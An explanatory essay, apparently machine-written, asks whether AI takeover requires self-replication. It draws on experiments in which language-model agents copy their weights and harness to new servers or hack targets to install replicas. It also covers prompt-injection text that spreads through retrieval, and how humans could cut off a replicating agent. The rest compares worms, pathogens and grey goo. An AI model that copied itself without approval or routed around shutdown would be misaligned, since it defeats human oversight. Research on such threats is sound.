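# Self-replication and AI takeover: whether an AI must copy itself to seize control, and whether a replicator without consciousness could threaten humanity

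## The two questions and what self-replication means

Self-replication is the process by which a system produces a working copy of itself that can also replicate. Bacteria and some computer programs do this. Since at least 2017, AI researchers have counted self-replication among the abilities that call for special caution in advanced AI systems, and since 2024 several groups have run experiments in which AI systems copied themselves from one computer to another. Much of this work is motivated by the fear of an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future without human consent and humans cannot take it back.

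The first question is whether an AI system would need to copy itself, or build the machines it runs on, before it could take control, and whether being able to replicate in these ways would be enough. The second is whether a replicating system that lacks experiences, which philosophers call phenomenal consciousness, could be as dangerous as one that has them. The two questions are independent, although stories about machines that wake up and multiply tend to combine them. A computer worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine without human help, replicates, but hardly anyone thinks it feels anything. A general who stages a coup is conscious and seizes a state without copying himself. So an AI system might replicate, be conscious, do both, or do neither, and it might seek power in any of these cases.

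### Models, weights and agents

These AI systems are mostly based on language models. A language model is a program that takes in text and calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is. It writes by picking one piece, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Its weights, a file of numbers set by training, store what it has learned. The file can contain from under a billion to hundreds of billions of numbers. Running a trained model is called inference, and it requires processors and enough memory to hold the weights. Each running copy is an instance. Some developers publish their weights so that anyone can download and run the model. Alibaba's Qwen family is an open-weight example that recurs in replication experiments. Other developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, keep the weights of their leading models on their own servers and let customers send text in and get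 text back.

A model on its own produces only text. To act on a computer, it needs a harness, which is software that turns its text into actions. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) used a standard kind of harness in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. The model describes the situation, lists what is still missing, makes a plan and writes a command. The harness runs the command and returns the result to the model, and this repeats until the model marks the task as finished. A model running in this kind of loop is called an agent.

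Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, points out that a language model cannot normally read its own weights, because they do the computing but never appear in the text the model receives. An agent with access to the file system can read the weights as a file on disk, so in practice it is the agent that replicates.

### Three conditions

The definition in the opening sentence has three conditions: the process must produce a working copy, the system itself must bring that copy about, and the copy must be able to repeat the process.

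Pan and colleagues use a similar definition. Their systems had to create, without human intervention, a separate running copy with the same functions on a device they could access. The copy had to be able to take new instructions and keep running without the original. In *SOCK*, a set of five test tasks for language models, Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025) also define replication as producing a running copy, but at the lowest level of their scale an agent need only duplicate its own code in the folder where it already sits. They report 26 successes in 40 attempts. This figure is not a rate of self-replication in the sense used here, because the tasks include that duplication and others that an agent can pass by starting some harmless process.

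Whether the copy can copy itself again is harder to check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) gives an account from the philosophy of biology on which replication requires copies of copies, each producing the next, and not just similar copies. E. F. Moore put the idea in mathematical form in 1962 for patterns in a cellular automaton, an infinite grid whose cells change by a fixed rule. In the version given in *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (Sayama and Nehaniv, 2024), a pattern replicates if, for every number N ≥ 1, there is a time when at least N copies of it exist. A pattern that makes three copies and then stops for good does not meet this definition.

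Pan and colleagues infer that a replica can itself replicate, since it has all the functions of the original, and do not test this in every trial. They count a trial as a success once the replica's model and harness respond. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) scores replication and chain replication separately. A replica that answers requests counts as a replication, and it counts as chain replication only if it goes on to attack a new target and install a further copy there.

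A small experiment by Hintze supports this caution. He used a tiny language model that writes out a program, which then trains a new tiny model to write out the same program. He sampled 20 offspring programs from each of three generations, and 14, 15 and 14 of them were exact copies. The rest contained copying errors, all of which prevented further replication. One faulty copy was nearly identical to the original, but a few wrong characters changed the name under which the program saved its trained model, so the software meant to run the model could not find it.

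### Copying and construction

A self-replicating system must bring about its own copy, but it can have help. Hintze notes that people often take self-replication to require building oneself from scratch, and that no known organism passes this test. Humans need a mate, and amino acids that their bodies cannot make. Genes replicate only with the help of elaborate molecular machinery. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* remarks that this machinery is easy to forget, just as people using a photocopier care about the page and ignore the machine that copies it.

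Programs that copy themselves also rely on their surroundings. Taylor's *On Self-Reproduction and Evolvability* examines Tierra, a 1990s computer environment in which short programs copied themselves and evolved. Each program carried the instructions for copying, but Tierra's operating system supplied most of the machinery that interpreted those instructions and decided when each one ran. Taylor treats the split between what a replicator carries and what its surroundings supply as a matter of degree. A workable test for self-replication is then whether the system's own structure or actions explain why the copy exists and what it contains, whatever else the copying required.

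Self-replication can mean copying or construction. Copying replicates information onto existing hardware. Construction also includes making the physical machine from raw materials or parts, as in the self-reproducing machine that the mathematician John von Neumann designed on paper in the 1940s and 1950s. The language-model agents of Pan's and Air's groups copied themselves but did not make computers. A population that grows by copying stops growing when it runs out of computers it can reach and run on, while one that constructs its own machines is limited by materials and energy.

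### Hard cases

A crystal growing in a saturated solution makes more of its own pattern, and fragments of it can seed further crystals. Von Neumann observed, in a passage that Taylor quotes, that growing crystals are self-reproductive "by any naive definition", though nobody is willing to call them that. He therefore required that a true self-reproducer be able to pass on mutations. Sayama and Nehaniv adopt this requirement for self-reproduction and use "self-replication" for exact copying. They also suggest that the physics of the surroundings, rather than any recognisable individual, produces the new crystals. Their clearest example is a family of cellular automata in which each cell takes the sum of its neighbours' states modulo a prime number. Any finite pattern replicates on such a grid, so the pattern contributes nothing to its own replication.

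The second diagnosis is more useful for AI. Hintze applies a Darwinian test and concludes that an agent that copies its weight file exactly replicates but cannot evolve. This matters for deciding whether the agent is alive, but an agent that cannot evolve can still be dangerous, because a thousand identical copies of a capable agent are still a thousand capable agents.

A fire spreads by lighting new fires, but the heat and colour of each new flame depend on its fuel and air and hardly at all on the flame that lit it. Fire resembles an automaton that Sayama and Nehaniv call spreading activation, in which a cell switches on whenever a neighbour is on. Each cell passes on only its "on" state. Fire is therefore not a replicator in the sense used here, though it can still do harm.

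Sayama and Nehaniv class the replication of prions, the misfolded proteins that cause Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, as borderline trivial. A prion doesn't make a new protein but causes an existing one to take on its shape. An AI agent arguably does something similar when it takes over an existing computer and changes what runs on it, but it transmits billions of numbers and the instructions for using them, which is far more information than a prion's shape.

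A virus is inert outside a cell, and inside one it relies on the host for materials, metabolism and copying machinery. It still counts as a self-replicator because its genome determines what the cell makes, and the new viruses can infect other cells.

A mule, the offspring of a horse and a donkey, can work, but it is not a copy of either parent and is almost always sterile. An AI counterpart would be a model that an agent installs on another server without a harness. It only answers questions, which is why Pan and colleagues consider installing a model less risky than replication.

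A program that prints its own code, which programmers call a quine, produces a perfect copy of its text but doesn't run it. If a person has to start each new program by hand, that person, not the program, produces the working copy. The same program does replicate in an environment that automatically runs whatever it prints, as the environment of Hintze's tiny models did. Whether a program is a self-replicator therefore depends partly on its environment, just as a virus can replicate in a lung but not in a jar.

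Lastly, when a *company starts a thousand instances of a model*, it makes a thousand working copies, but the model has not replicated itself. This case matters because large numbers of identical AI systems can exist, with full human approval, even if none of them can copy itself.

If a user tells an agent to copy itself, and the agent rents the server, moves the files and starts the copy, that is self-replication, because the agent carried out the steps. This doesn't show whether the agent would have done so without being told. Air and colleagues distinguish capability, which is whether a system can replicate if it tries, from propensity, which is whether it tries.

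### What an AI system would copy

Air and colleagues divide the copying task into three parts: the weights, the harness, and the prompt, the text that tells the model what to do. An agent that transfers all three creates a replica that needs only a machine, power and, if it is to spread, a network. The difficulty is finding a powerful enough machine. Their agents ran a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on one data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and a 122-billion-parameter model on two. An ordinary office computer is far less powerful, but such hardware is not rare in data centres.

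An agent built on Claude or GPT cannot self-replicate in this sense because it has no access to its own weights. When Air and colleagues tested such agents, they gave them Qwen weights to install instead, so the agents produced a working Qwen agent rather than a copy of themselves. The result is evidence of hacking and installation skills, but it is not self-replication as defined above, even though the new Qwen agent might go on to replicate in the full sense.

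An agent that rents its model from someone else has much less to copy. OpenClaw, an open-source harness that became popular in early 2026, lets a few text files define an agent's character, instructions and memory. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a forum essay from that spring, estimates the size of these files at about 50 kilobytes, compared with roughly a terabyte for the weights of a 500-billion-parameter model. To replicate, the agent rents a server, installs the freely available harness, uploads its files and starts the copy. The copy then needs a host that keeps the server running, a source of money once free accounts run out, and a model provider that keeps serving its requests. Humans can stop the copy by cutting off any of these, though an agent can switch providers, and one that uses an open-weight model doesn't need a commercial model provider. The essay compares such agents to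 computer viruses and describes them as unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

Pan and colleagues would not count an agent that copies itself but still calls a company's server to run its model. They tested mainly open-weight models because a company can stop both an agent and its replica by switching off the server they call. But viruses replicate even though they depend on cells. It seems best to say that the agent replicates and the model does not, while noting that the agent still depends on the company. A virus has many separate hosts, whereas one firm may be able to stop every copy of an agent that rents its model.

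The smallest thing that can spread is the prompt alone. Air and colleagues cite 2024 work in which adversarial text passed between applications built on language models, through the documents those applications look up when they answer. This text contains no model or harness. It can spread only through applications that read outside text, follow instructions hidden in it and pass it on.

An agent could also train a new model instead of copying the old one. Hintze tried this with Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest models available, by training a new network on the parent model's output. After two billion tokens (fragments of words) and about two days on a rented processor, the child's margin over chance on standard tests was about a third of its parent's. Copying the file would have cost almost nothing and produced an exact copy.

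### How replication came to be on the list of dangers

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), which came out of a conference of AI researchers in California, are an early and influential source. Under Principle 22, systems designed to improve or replicate themselves "in a manner that could lead to rapidly increasing quality or quantity" should be subject to strict safety and control measures. The principle does not mention takeover. Pan and colleagues cite the document as a warning that self-replication and self-improvement are sufficient for AI to outsmart humanity, which is a much stronger claim than the signatories endorsed.

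Seven years later, scientists from China and the West agreed on stricter wording at a meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), says that AI systems must not be able to copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. The red line covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability, so a model that trained its own successor would cross it, but a company running a thousand instances of a model would not. The statement lists power seeking as a separate red line, and the signatories did not claim that one leads to the other. The World Economic Forum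 (2025) has since given unauthorized self-replication as an example of what such red lines should forbid.

AI developers, by contrast, have given autonomous replication less weight in their safety policies. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic at first treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024, and dropped it from its safeguard thresholds in 2026. They also report that OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer delays releases.

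### Three meanings of "prerequisite"

People who call self-replication a prerequisite for takeover may mean any of three claims. Here T stands for a takeover by some AI system, and R stands for that system's ability to replicate.

- **Necessary:** without the ability there is no takeover, so P(T | not R) = 0.
- **Sufficient:** with the ability takeover follows, so P(T | R) = 1.
- **Contributory:** the ability makes takeover likelier, so P(T | R) > P(T | not R), with the system's other abilities and its situation held the same.

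One realistic route to control without replication is enough to refute the claim that replication is necessary for takeover, and one replicator that spreads without gaining control is enough to refute the claim that it is sufficient. Neither would refute the claim that replication contributes to takeover, and that claim is enough for a red line to make sense. Each claim also has a version for copying and a version for construction, and one version can be true while the other is false. An AI system might take control without building a machine, then be unable to keep control once the computers it runs on begin to fail.

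*Personality Self-Replicators* observes that a model advanced enough to copy its own weights out of its developer's control is already advanced enough for takeover to be a real risk. If so, the ability to replicate and the risk of takeover would rise together even if replication added nothing to that risk, because both follow from skill at planning and at breaking into computers. To show that replication itself contributes, one has to compare a system that can copy itself with an equally skilled system in the same position that cannot.

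## Computer viruses and worms: replication without a mind

Two equally skilled systems of which only one can copy itself are hard to find, but software offers a simpler case, in which programs replicate with almost no skill. Worms have spread across the internet since 1988, and researchers recorded the spread of some minute by minute. These programs had no picture of the world and made no plans, so they show how far copying can go with only a few tricks written by a programmer.

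### Cohen's definition and his proof

People wrote self-copying programs before anyone had a theory of them. BBVA OpenMind's *The History of Computer Viruses* describes one that a programmer named Skrenta wrote as a joke on his friends, whose Apple II computers were infected by a game diskette. The theory came from the American computer scientist Fred Cohen (1984), who used the word "virus" for any program that can spread by altering others so that each contains "a possibly evolved copy" of it. An infected program can infect others, so a virus replicates in the full sense, and the words "possibly evolved" allow a copy to differ from its parent.

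Cohen conceived his first virus on 3 November 1983, for a weekly seminar on computer security. In *Experiments with Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1984) explains that he ran his tests with the administrators' consent and avoided relying on programming errors because he wanted to expose a weakness in security policy itself. When a user runs an infected program, it acts with that user's permissions and can alter any program the user can alter. If a colleague then runs one of those altered programs, the virus gains the colleague's permissions too. Better-written software would not stop this as long as people share programs. Cohen thought isolation was the only policy anyone could then prove safe.

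Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, also proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program is a virus. If such a detector D existed, someone could write a program P that runs D on P itself. P would infect nothing if D reported a virus and infect other programs if D reported no virus, so D would be wrong either way. Alan Turing used the same kind of argument in 1936 to show that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program will ever stop running.

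The proof rules out only a detector that always answers and never errs. A detector could still recognise every virus seen so far, or catch all viruses but also raise false alarms. A detector that flags every program does the latter, but it is useless. The proof also doesn't make any particular virus undetectable, since P defeats D but another detector may catch P. Defenders can also protect machines without detecting viruses, for example by preventing programs from altering one another, or by wiping a machine and reinstalling everything from clean copies. The proof gives clever viruses no advantage over clever defenders, because P is only a few lines long and D fails on it however intelligent D is.

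Defenders don't have to catch every copy, because an outbreak dies out if they remove copies faster than new ones appear.

### The arithmetic of an outbreak

Code Red, a worm of July 2001, attacked computers running Microsoft's IIS web server. Each infected machine picked internet addresses at random, tried the same flaw at each one, and sent over a copy of the worm wherever the flaw was present. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, modelled the spread with a single equation. Let a be the infected share of all vulnerable machines. Let K be the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine finds per hour at the start, when nearly all of them are still healthy. Later, a share a of its finds already have the worm, so it infects only K(1 − a) new machines per hour. This gives

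da/dt = K a (1 − a).

This is the logistic equation, which also describes epidemics in which everyone is equally likely to infect everyone else. Its solution is a = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T))), where T is the time when the worm has infected half of the vulnerable machines. Well before T, the infected share grows exponentially and doubles every (ln 2)/K hours. Growth slows after T because fewer vulnerable machines remain uninfected.

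Staniford and colleagues fitted the equation to the hourly number of probes that reached one organisation, the Chemical Abstracts Service, and obtained a K of about 1.8 per hour, or a doubling time of 23 minutes. Moore, Shannon and claffy, in *Code-Red*, counted just over 359,000 infected addresses. If the outbreak began with one machine out of 360,000, the worm needed ln(359,999)/1.8 = 7.1 hours to reach half of them.

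The result agrees well with observations. Moore and Shannon (2001), in *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)*, put the start at around 10:00 UTC on 19 July, so the halfway point should fall shortly after 17:00. The curve fitted by Staniford and colleagues reaches that point at 16:54. The equation also predicts a peak of KN/4 new infections per hour for N vulnerable machines, which here comes to 2,700 a minute. Moore and Shannon observed more than 2,000 a minute, but the exact peak is unknown because of a gap in their data.

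The figure of 360,000 is the weaker of the two inputs, because it counts only the machines that caught the worm, not all those that could have. This hardly affects the answer, since with K fixed, the time to the halfway point depends on the logarithm of the number of machines. A million vulnerable machines would have added only 34 minutes, while halving K would have doubled the time.

K is the number of addresses an infected machine tries per hour, multiplied by the share of all addresses that belong to vulnerable machines. Staniford and colleagues simulated a worm that made 10 attempts a second, with 300,000 vulnerable machines among about 4.3 billion addresses. These figures give a K of 2.5 vulnerable machines found per hour, and the simulation gave 2.6. Patching a machine therefore protects it and also slows the worm everywhere else, because more of the worm's attempts fail.

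Code Red's second outbreak, on 1 August, shows this effect. K had fallen to about 0.7, and Staniford and colleagues inferred that owners had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable systems. That estimate was probably too high. Moore and colleagues probed a random 10,000 of the originally infected machines every day and found that the patched share rose from 32 to 64 per cent only after the worm had returned, despite heavy news coverage beforehand.

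The equation does not yet include cleanup. Suppose owners remove infected machines at a rate g, so that an infection lasts 1/g hours on average. Early growth is then K − g, and each infected machine infects R = K/g others before its owner removes it. If R is below 1, the outbreak dies out. With a K of 1.8 and an average of ten hours to removal, g is 0.1 and R is 18, and early growth slows only from 1.8 to 1.7. To bring R below 1 through faster removal alone, owners would have had to remove infected machines within 33 minutes on average. If removal still took ten hours, they would have had to patch about 94 per cent of the vulnerable machines in advance, leaving fewer than one in eighteen open to infection.

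A worm's spread also depends on whether machines can be reinfected after removal. Code Red lived only in memory, so a reboot cleared it, but the flaw remained and the machine could catch the worm again. If owners only rebooted, the infected share would settle at 1 − 1/R, where new infections balance removals, and the worm would never die out.

Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002), in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, built a fuller model, in which owners patch healthy machines and clean infected ones, and the worm's own traffic slows the network. They concluded that Code Red had infected about 60 per cent of the vulnerable machines online by 19:00 UTC, whereas Staniford and colleagues thought it had found nearly all of them by then. The fuller model explains why the worm's probes became less frequent during the last hours of 19 July, which the simple one cannot. But Zou and colleagues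 chose five parameters to match the data, so the good fit is weaker evidence than it looks. Those parameters give an R of 16. If that is roughly right, cleaning and patching slowed the worm that day but did not come close to stopping it, and it stopped at midnight UTC only because its author had programmed it to.

### From the Morris worm to NotPetya

Researchers at Xerox wrote harmless worms in 1982 to do chores such as posting announcements across a network. Robert T. Morris wrote the first worm to cause widespread trouble and released it at 18:00 on 2 November 1988. According to Moore and colleagues, a Harvard programmer posted a warning at 00:34 the next morning that a virus might be loose on the internet. By then the worm's tasks were using up the capacity of Sun and VAX computers across the United States and bringing them to a halt. The number of machines it infected is uncertain. The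 usual estimate is a tenth of the computers then on the internet, a figure that a participant repeated in *Hard data on network impact of the "Code Red" worm*, a NANOG discussion among network operators.

Code Red infected far more machines but did little to them. Its author also programmed it to flood the White House website with traffic, but aimed at a fixed numerical address, which made the attack trivial to disable. Moore and colleagues cite an estimate that recovering from Code Red and Code Red II, an unrelated worm that used the same flaw two weeks later, cost $2.6 billion. Moore and Shannon thought it was lucky that Code Red had not done more harm, since it could easily have corrupted data or erased disks.

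Slammer, also called Sapphire, spread much faster than Code Red. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) report in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that on 25 January 2003 the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds, and that the worm reached over 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. The whole worm fitted into a single 404-byte packet, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its connection allowed, whereas Code Red had to wait for each address to reply. After about three minutes Slammer was making 55 million infection attempts a second, and its growth slowed because it was clogging the networks it spread through.

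The 8.5-second doubling time may be a slight overestimate. The paper equates it with seven new infections per machine per minute, but at that rate the growth equation gives a doubling time of about six seconds. A similar conversion may explain why the paper gives Code Red a doubling time of 37 minutes rather than 23. With either doubling time for Slammer, R would have fallen below 1 only if people had cleaned the average infected machine within about ten seconds. Operators began filtering out Slammer's traffic within an hour, which relieved the networks but came far too late to limit the spread.

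Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines. It carried no destructive code, but its traffic alone led to cancelled flights, cash machine failures and disrupted elections. Nicholas Weaver, one of the investigators, told SpaceDaily that a slightly larger version could have erased the hard drives of infected machines.

Later worms were more useful to the people who released them. Conficker, which appeared in late 2008, took over millions of Windows computers and joined them into a botnet, a network of hijacked machines controlled remotely. Its operators did surprisingly little with it, partly because security companies and internet registries blocked many of the web domains they could have used to send orders. Mirai (2016) gathered several hundred thousand devices by logging into cameras and home routers with their factory-set passwords, which required no programming error. In October of that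 year, people used a Mirai botnet to flood Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, with traffic. For hours, many users could not reach Twitter and other large sites.

The two most damaging cases date from 2017. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* that WannaCry encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, stopped most of its spread by registering a web domain that the worm checked before it ran. NotPetya followed the next month and caused more than 10 billion dollars of damage, a figure that Guan and colleagues take from the journalist Andy Greenberg. That was roughly 0.01 per cent of world output that year, which was about 80 trillion dollars.

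This record shows that the ability to self-replicate is not enough for a system to take control. Slammer's R was far above 1 and it reached nearly every machine it could infect, yet it gained no control over human decisions. The record also partly answers the question about consciousness, because programs that hardly anyone believes are conscious shut down hospital systems and cost companies billions. Whether such a program could do vastly more harm depends on what limited the harm from these worms.

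### Why none came near to threatening humanity

Computer worms have not threatened humanity partly because nobody tried to make them do so. Whoever wrote Code Red and Slammer could have made them destructive and didn't, so the damage they did doesn't show how much a worm could do. Staniford and colleagues argued in 2002 that an attacker who prepared a list of targets in advance could infect almost every vulnerable server on the internet in under thirty seconds. They also described a slower worm that would hide in ordinary traffic between file-sharing programs and might take control of 10 million machines unnoticed. They thought control of even a million could matter in a war between nations. Both attacks would require a better-prepared author but not an intelligent worm. Speed was therefore not what kept worms from threatening humanity.

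**A fixed set of exploits.** Each of these worms could break in only by using methods its author had supplied. Nimda, a worm of September 2001, had at least five, including the use of back doors that Code Red II had left on infected machines. A computer vulnerable to none of these methods was safe from Nimda. This limit does come from a lack of intelligence, since a human intruder who fails with one method looks for another. Guan and colleagues set out to remove it with a worm that uses a language model to work out an attack for each target.

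**These worms could not gain new abilities.** The first version of Code Red, released a week before the outbreak, had a faulty random number generator. Every copy worked through the same lists of addresses, so the worm kept trying machines that were already infected or immune, and it spread slowly. No copy could detect or repair the fault, and the epidemic began only when somebody released a corrected version. Intelligence would also have removed this limit. Evolution could in principle have done so without intelligence, but it needs copies that vary and still work. These worms made exact copies, so 359,000 Code Reds had no abilities that a single one lacked.

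Microsoft had published a patch for the flaw Code Red exploited more than three weeks before the outbreak, and one for Slammer's about six months before. A patch for the flaw that WannaCry and NotPetya shared had also been available for months. A single patch could stop a worm completely because the worm had no other way in, so patching worked partly because worms lacked intelligence. But owners were slow to install patches. In mid-August 2001, when Moore and colleagues checked machines that had caught Code Red, owners had patched 66 per cent of them in Britain and 13 per cent in China. A more capable program would have to find new flaws faster than people closed the old ones. Rohlf (2024), in *AI Replication*, expects defenders to gain more than attackers from AI that can find flaws, because they can use it to repair their own systems first. That depends on how quickly owners install the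 repairs, and their record is poor.

Computer systems vary, which limits how far a worm can spread. Code Red could infect only machines that ran Windows 2000 with IIS installed. Code Red II crashed Windows NT machines when it tried to infect them. Rohlf points out that attackers could reliably exploit the flaw behind WannaCry and NotPetya only on older versions of Windows. A program that understood many kinds of system could overcome this limit, so it is mostly a limit of intelligence. But some computers have no network connection, and however skilled a program is, it can reach them only if someone or something carries it there.

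Some worms had kill switches, which their authors had included by choice or by mistake. Code Red followed a monthly timetable, Code Red II was set to die on 1 October 2001, and WannaCry checked for a web domain, which let Hutchins stop it. A program that understood its own code could presumably remove such a switch, but its author could also have left the switch out. The switches weren't reliable either. According to Staniford and colleagues, Code Red survived its July shutdown because some infected machines had inaccurate clocks, and it spread again from those machines on 1 August.

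**Attackers' interests.** Internet-wide worms became rarer after the 2000s, and Rohlf attributes this partly to money and secrecy. A flaw that gives access to thousands of machines is worth more to a spy or criminal who exploits it quietly than to one who releases a worm that every security company notices within the hour. Software also became harder to exploit, and defenders reacted faster. The economic part of this explanation depends on what the people who release worms want, not on how intelligent the worms are. It would not restrain a program that spread for its own reasons, although such a program would also have to choose between spreading fast and staying hidden.

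**Recoverable damage.** A reboot removed Code Red. Even when a worm destroys files, people can restore them from backups if they have kept any, and the computers usually still work. A more skilled attacker could look for the backups and destroy them first. But a computer program can harm people only through what computers control, such as payments, hospital records or electricity, and in the cases so far people restored these services or found ways around the failure before the harm spread much further. An attack that hit many of these systems at once, and again whenever people repaired them, could do more lasting harm, but no worm in this record could have sustained one.

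**Hardware that people maintain.** Moore and colleagues sorted the machines infected by the Code Red worm by time zone and found that the number of active infections rose sharply at about eight in the morning local time and fell in the afternoon and evening. Many of the hosts seem to have been office computers whose users didn't know they were running a web server and switched them off when they went home. The worm depended on people to buy these machines, power them, replace their parts and keep the network running. A worm that erased its hosts' disks would have destroyed its own copies. A far more intelligent program would still need power and working processors. It could pay or deceive the people who run the machines, but it would still need those people, or something else able to do their work.

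## Pathogens, mirror bacteria and nanomachines

Computer worms need machines that people build and power. A bacterium builds copies of itself from what it eats, so it can live without human help. Its descendants can also gain new abilities through mutation, which copies of Code Red could not. A bacterium has no more of a mind than Code Red had, yet bacteria and other pathogens have killed far more people than any computer worm. Whether such a replicator could destroy a species or a civilisation depends on what stops it from multiplying.

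### Why exponential growth stops

A typical bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram, and some species can double in number every 20 minutes. The Earth weighs about 6 × 10^27 grams, as much as 6 × 10^39 bacteria. Starting from one bacterium, it would take about 132 doublings to reach that number, or 44 hours at that rate.

Real populations soon fall below this curve. Roughly 5 × 10^30 bacteria live on Earth. One bacterium's descendants could reach that number in 34 hours at the same pace, but bacteria have been dividing for more than three billion years. To keep their numbers within bounds, an average of one of the two cells from each division must die before it divides again.

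Bacteria in a flask of broth run out of food or oxygen, or poison themselves with the acids they excrete. A colony on a solid surface also runs short of space. Only the cells near its edge reach fresh food, so the colony spreads at a roughly steady speed and its area grows with the square of time, which is far slower than repeated doubling. Every new cell also takes energy to build, and sunlight delivers a limited amount of energy to a given area.

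Outside the laboratory, other organisms kill bacteria. Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, name bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria, as the most common cause of bacterial death. Inside an animal, the immune system does much of the killing. A population grows only while births outpace deaths, that is, while R is above 1.

These limits ensure that growth stops, but it can stop soon enough to save the planet and still too late to save an animal or a species. At full speed, a single cell would grow into a kilogram of bacteria in 50 doublings, or 17 hours, and an infected person would die well before then.

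### Epidemics among humans

The Black Death, an epidemic of plague, reached Europe in 1347 and killed between a third and a half of the population within about five years. Smallpox killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century. Estimates of deaths from the 1918 influenza range from 17 million to 100 million, or between 1 and 6 per cent of the about 1.8 billion people alive at the time.

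None of these diseases came near to killing everyone, and European states, churches and markets survived the Black Death. Disease came closest to destroying civilisations in the Americas after 1492, when smallpox, measles and other infections reached people who had no immunity from earlier exposure. Together with war and forced labour, these infections reduced the population by perhaps 90 per cent over the next century or so. In 1520 the smallpox virus, which has no aims, weakened the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, before Spanish soldiers and their local allies attacked and captured it the following year.

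Europe's survival of the plague in the fourteenth century is an uncertain guide to how a modern society would fare. Most Europeans then grew their own food, whereas a modern city depends on the people who run its power stations, waterworks and deliveries, so it might fail at a lower death toll. But medicine has improved since then. Medieval doctors did not know what caused plague, and by 1980 vaccination had eradicated smallpox.

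### When a disease can kill its last host

Suppose that a disease kills everyone who catches it, and that each case at first infects three others. As hosts die, each new case meets fewer living ones. Once two-thirds of the population have caught the disease, R has fallen from 3 to 1 and the outbreak begins to shrink. It still infects many more on the way down. In the standard model of an epidemic, the share s that never catches it satisfies

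s = e^(−3(1 − s)),

which gives an s of about 0.06. So 6 per cent of the population survives a disease from which nobody recovers. Out of eight billion people, that would be 480 million.

The model assumes that survivors meet less often as their numbers fall. That may not hold for animals that keep gathering in herds or roosts, in which case the disease can spread until none are left. Small populations are also at risk. If 6 per cent of 500 island animals survive, only 30 remain, and a bad season could kill them. Cooper and Sweere make the same point about predators. A predator that eats only one kind of prey starves before it catches the last of them, unless the prey population is small or scattered, or the predator has something else to eat. A pathogen can likewise persist by infecting another host species.

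The native rats of Christmas Island, in the Indian Ocean, probably died out in this way. Black rats arrived in 1899, and within a decade both native species had apparently disappeared. Wyatt, Campos and colleagues (2008), in *Historical Mammal Extinction on Christmas Island*, searched museum specimens for genetic traces of a single-celled parasite common in black rats. They found it in native rats collected after the black rats came, but not in those collected before. People on the island had also seen many sick native rats in the early 1900s.

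*Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions* treats this as a strong indication, but notes that nobody can now test how deadly the parasite was to the extinct species. Even so, according to *Infectious Disease, Endangerment, and Extinction*, no other study has met the criteria for naming disease as the primary cause of a mammal's extinction. If the parasite was responsible, it could kill every native rat without dying out itself because it could still live in the black rats.

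Amphibians have suffered much greater losses. The chytrid fungus *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis* infects their skin and upsets their balance of water and salts until the heart stops. *Biodiversity is decimated by the cascading effects of the amphibian-killing chytrid fungus* reports a global assessment that linked the fungus to declines in at least 500 species, 90 of which are extinct. The extinct species make up about 1 per cent of the 8,400 described amphibian species.

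The evidence for individual species is often thin. Heard, Smith and Ripp (2011), in *Examining the Evidence for Chytridiomycosis in Threatened Amphibian Species*, found that researchers had confirmed the disease in only 14 per cent of the threatened and extinct amphibians that the international Red List described as at risk from the fungus. This review predates the count of 90 and dealt with listed threats rather than proven extinctions, but it is a reason to treat the 90 as an estimate.

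The fungus can outlast its victims because it does not depend on any one species. A species that tolerates it can keep it circulating while a vulnerable neighbour disappears. According to *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis infection in amphibians predates first known epizootic in Costa Rica*, the fungus seems to live alongside its hosts in South Korea, Brazil and South Africa, but it has caused repeated die-offs elsewhere in the Americas. Some strains are less deadly than others. In *Riders of a Modern-Day Ark*, the ecologist Ross Alford said he strongly suspected that the fungus also lives on things other than amphibians, though he had no proof.

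Smallpox infected only humans and could not survive for long outside them, so it died out once vaccinators had protected enough people.

### Grey goo

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler described an artificial replicator with far fewer limits in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986). He imagined assemblers, machines about the size of a bacterium or smaller that would build things atom by atom, including more assemblers. In a passage that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reprints, one assembler floats in a bottle of chemicals and copies itself in 1,000 seconds. Its copies replicate at the same rate, so after ten hours the number has doubled 36 times, to more than 68 billion.

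Drexler warned that tough, omnivorous self-replicating nanomachines could escape, outcompete real bacteria and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This became known as the grey goo problem. The machines would use living things as raw material without needing any hostility towards them.

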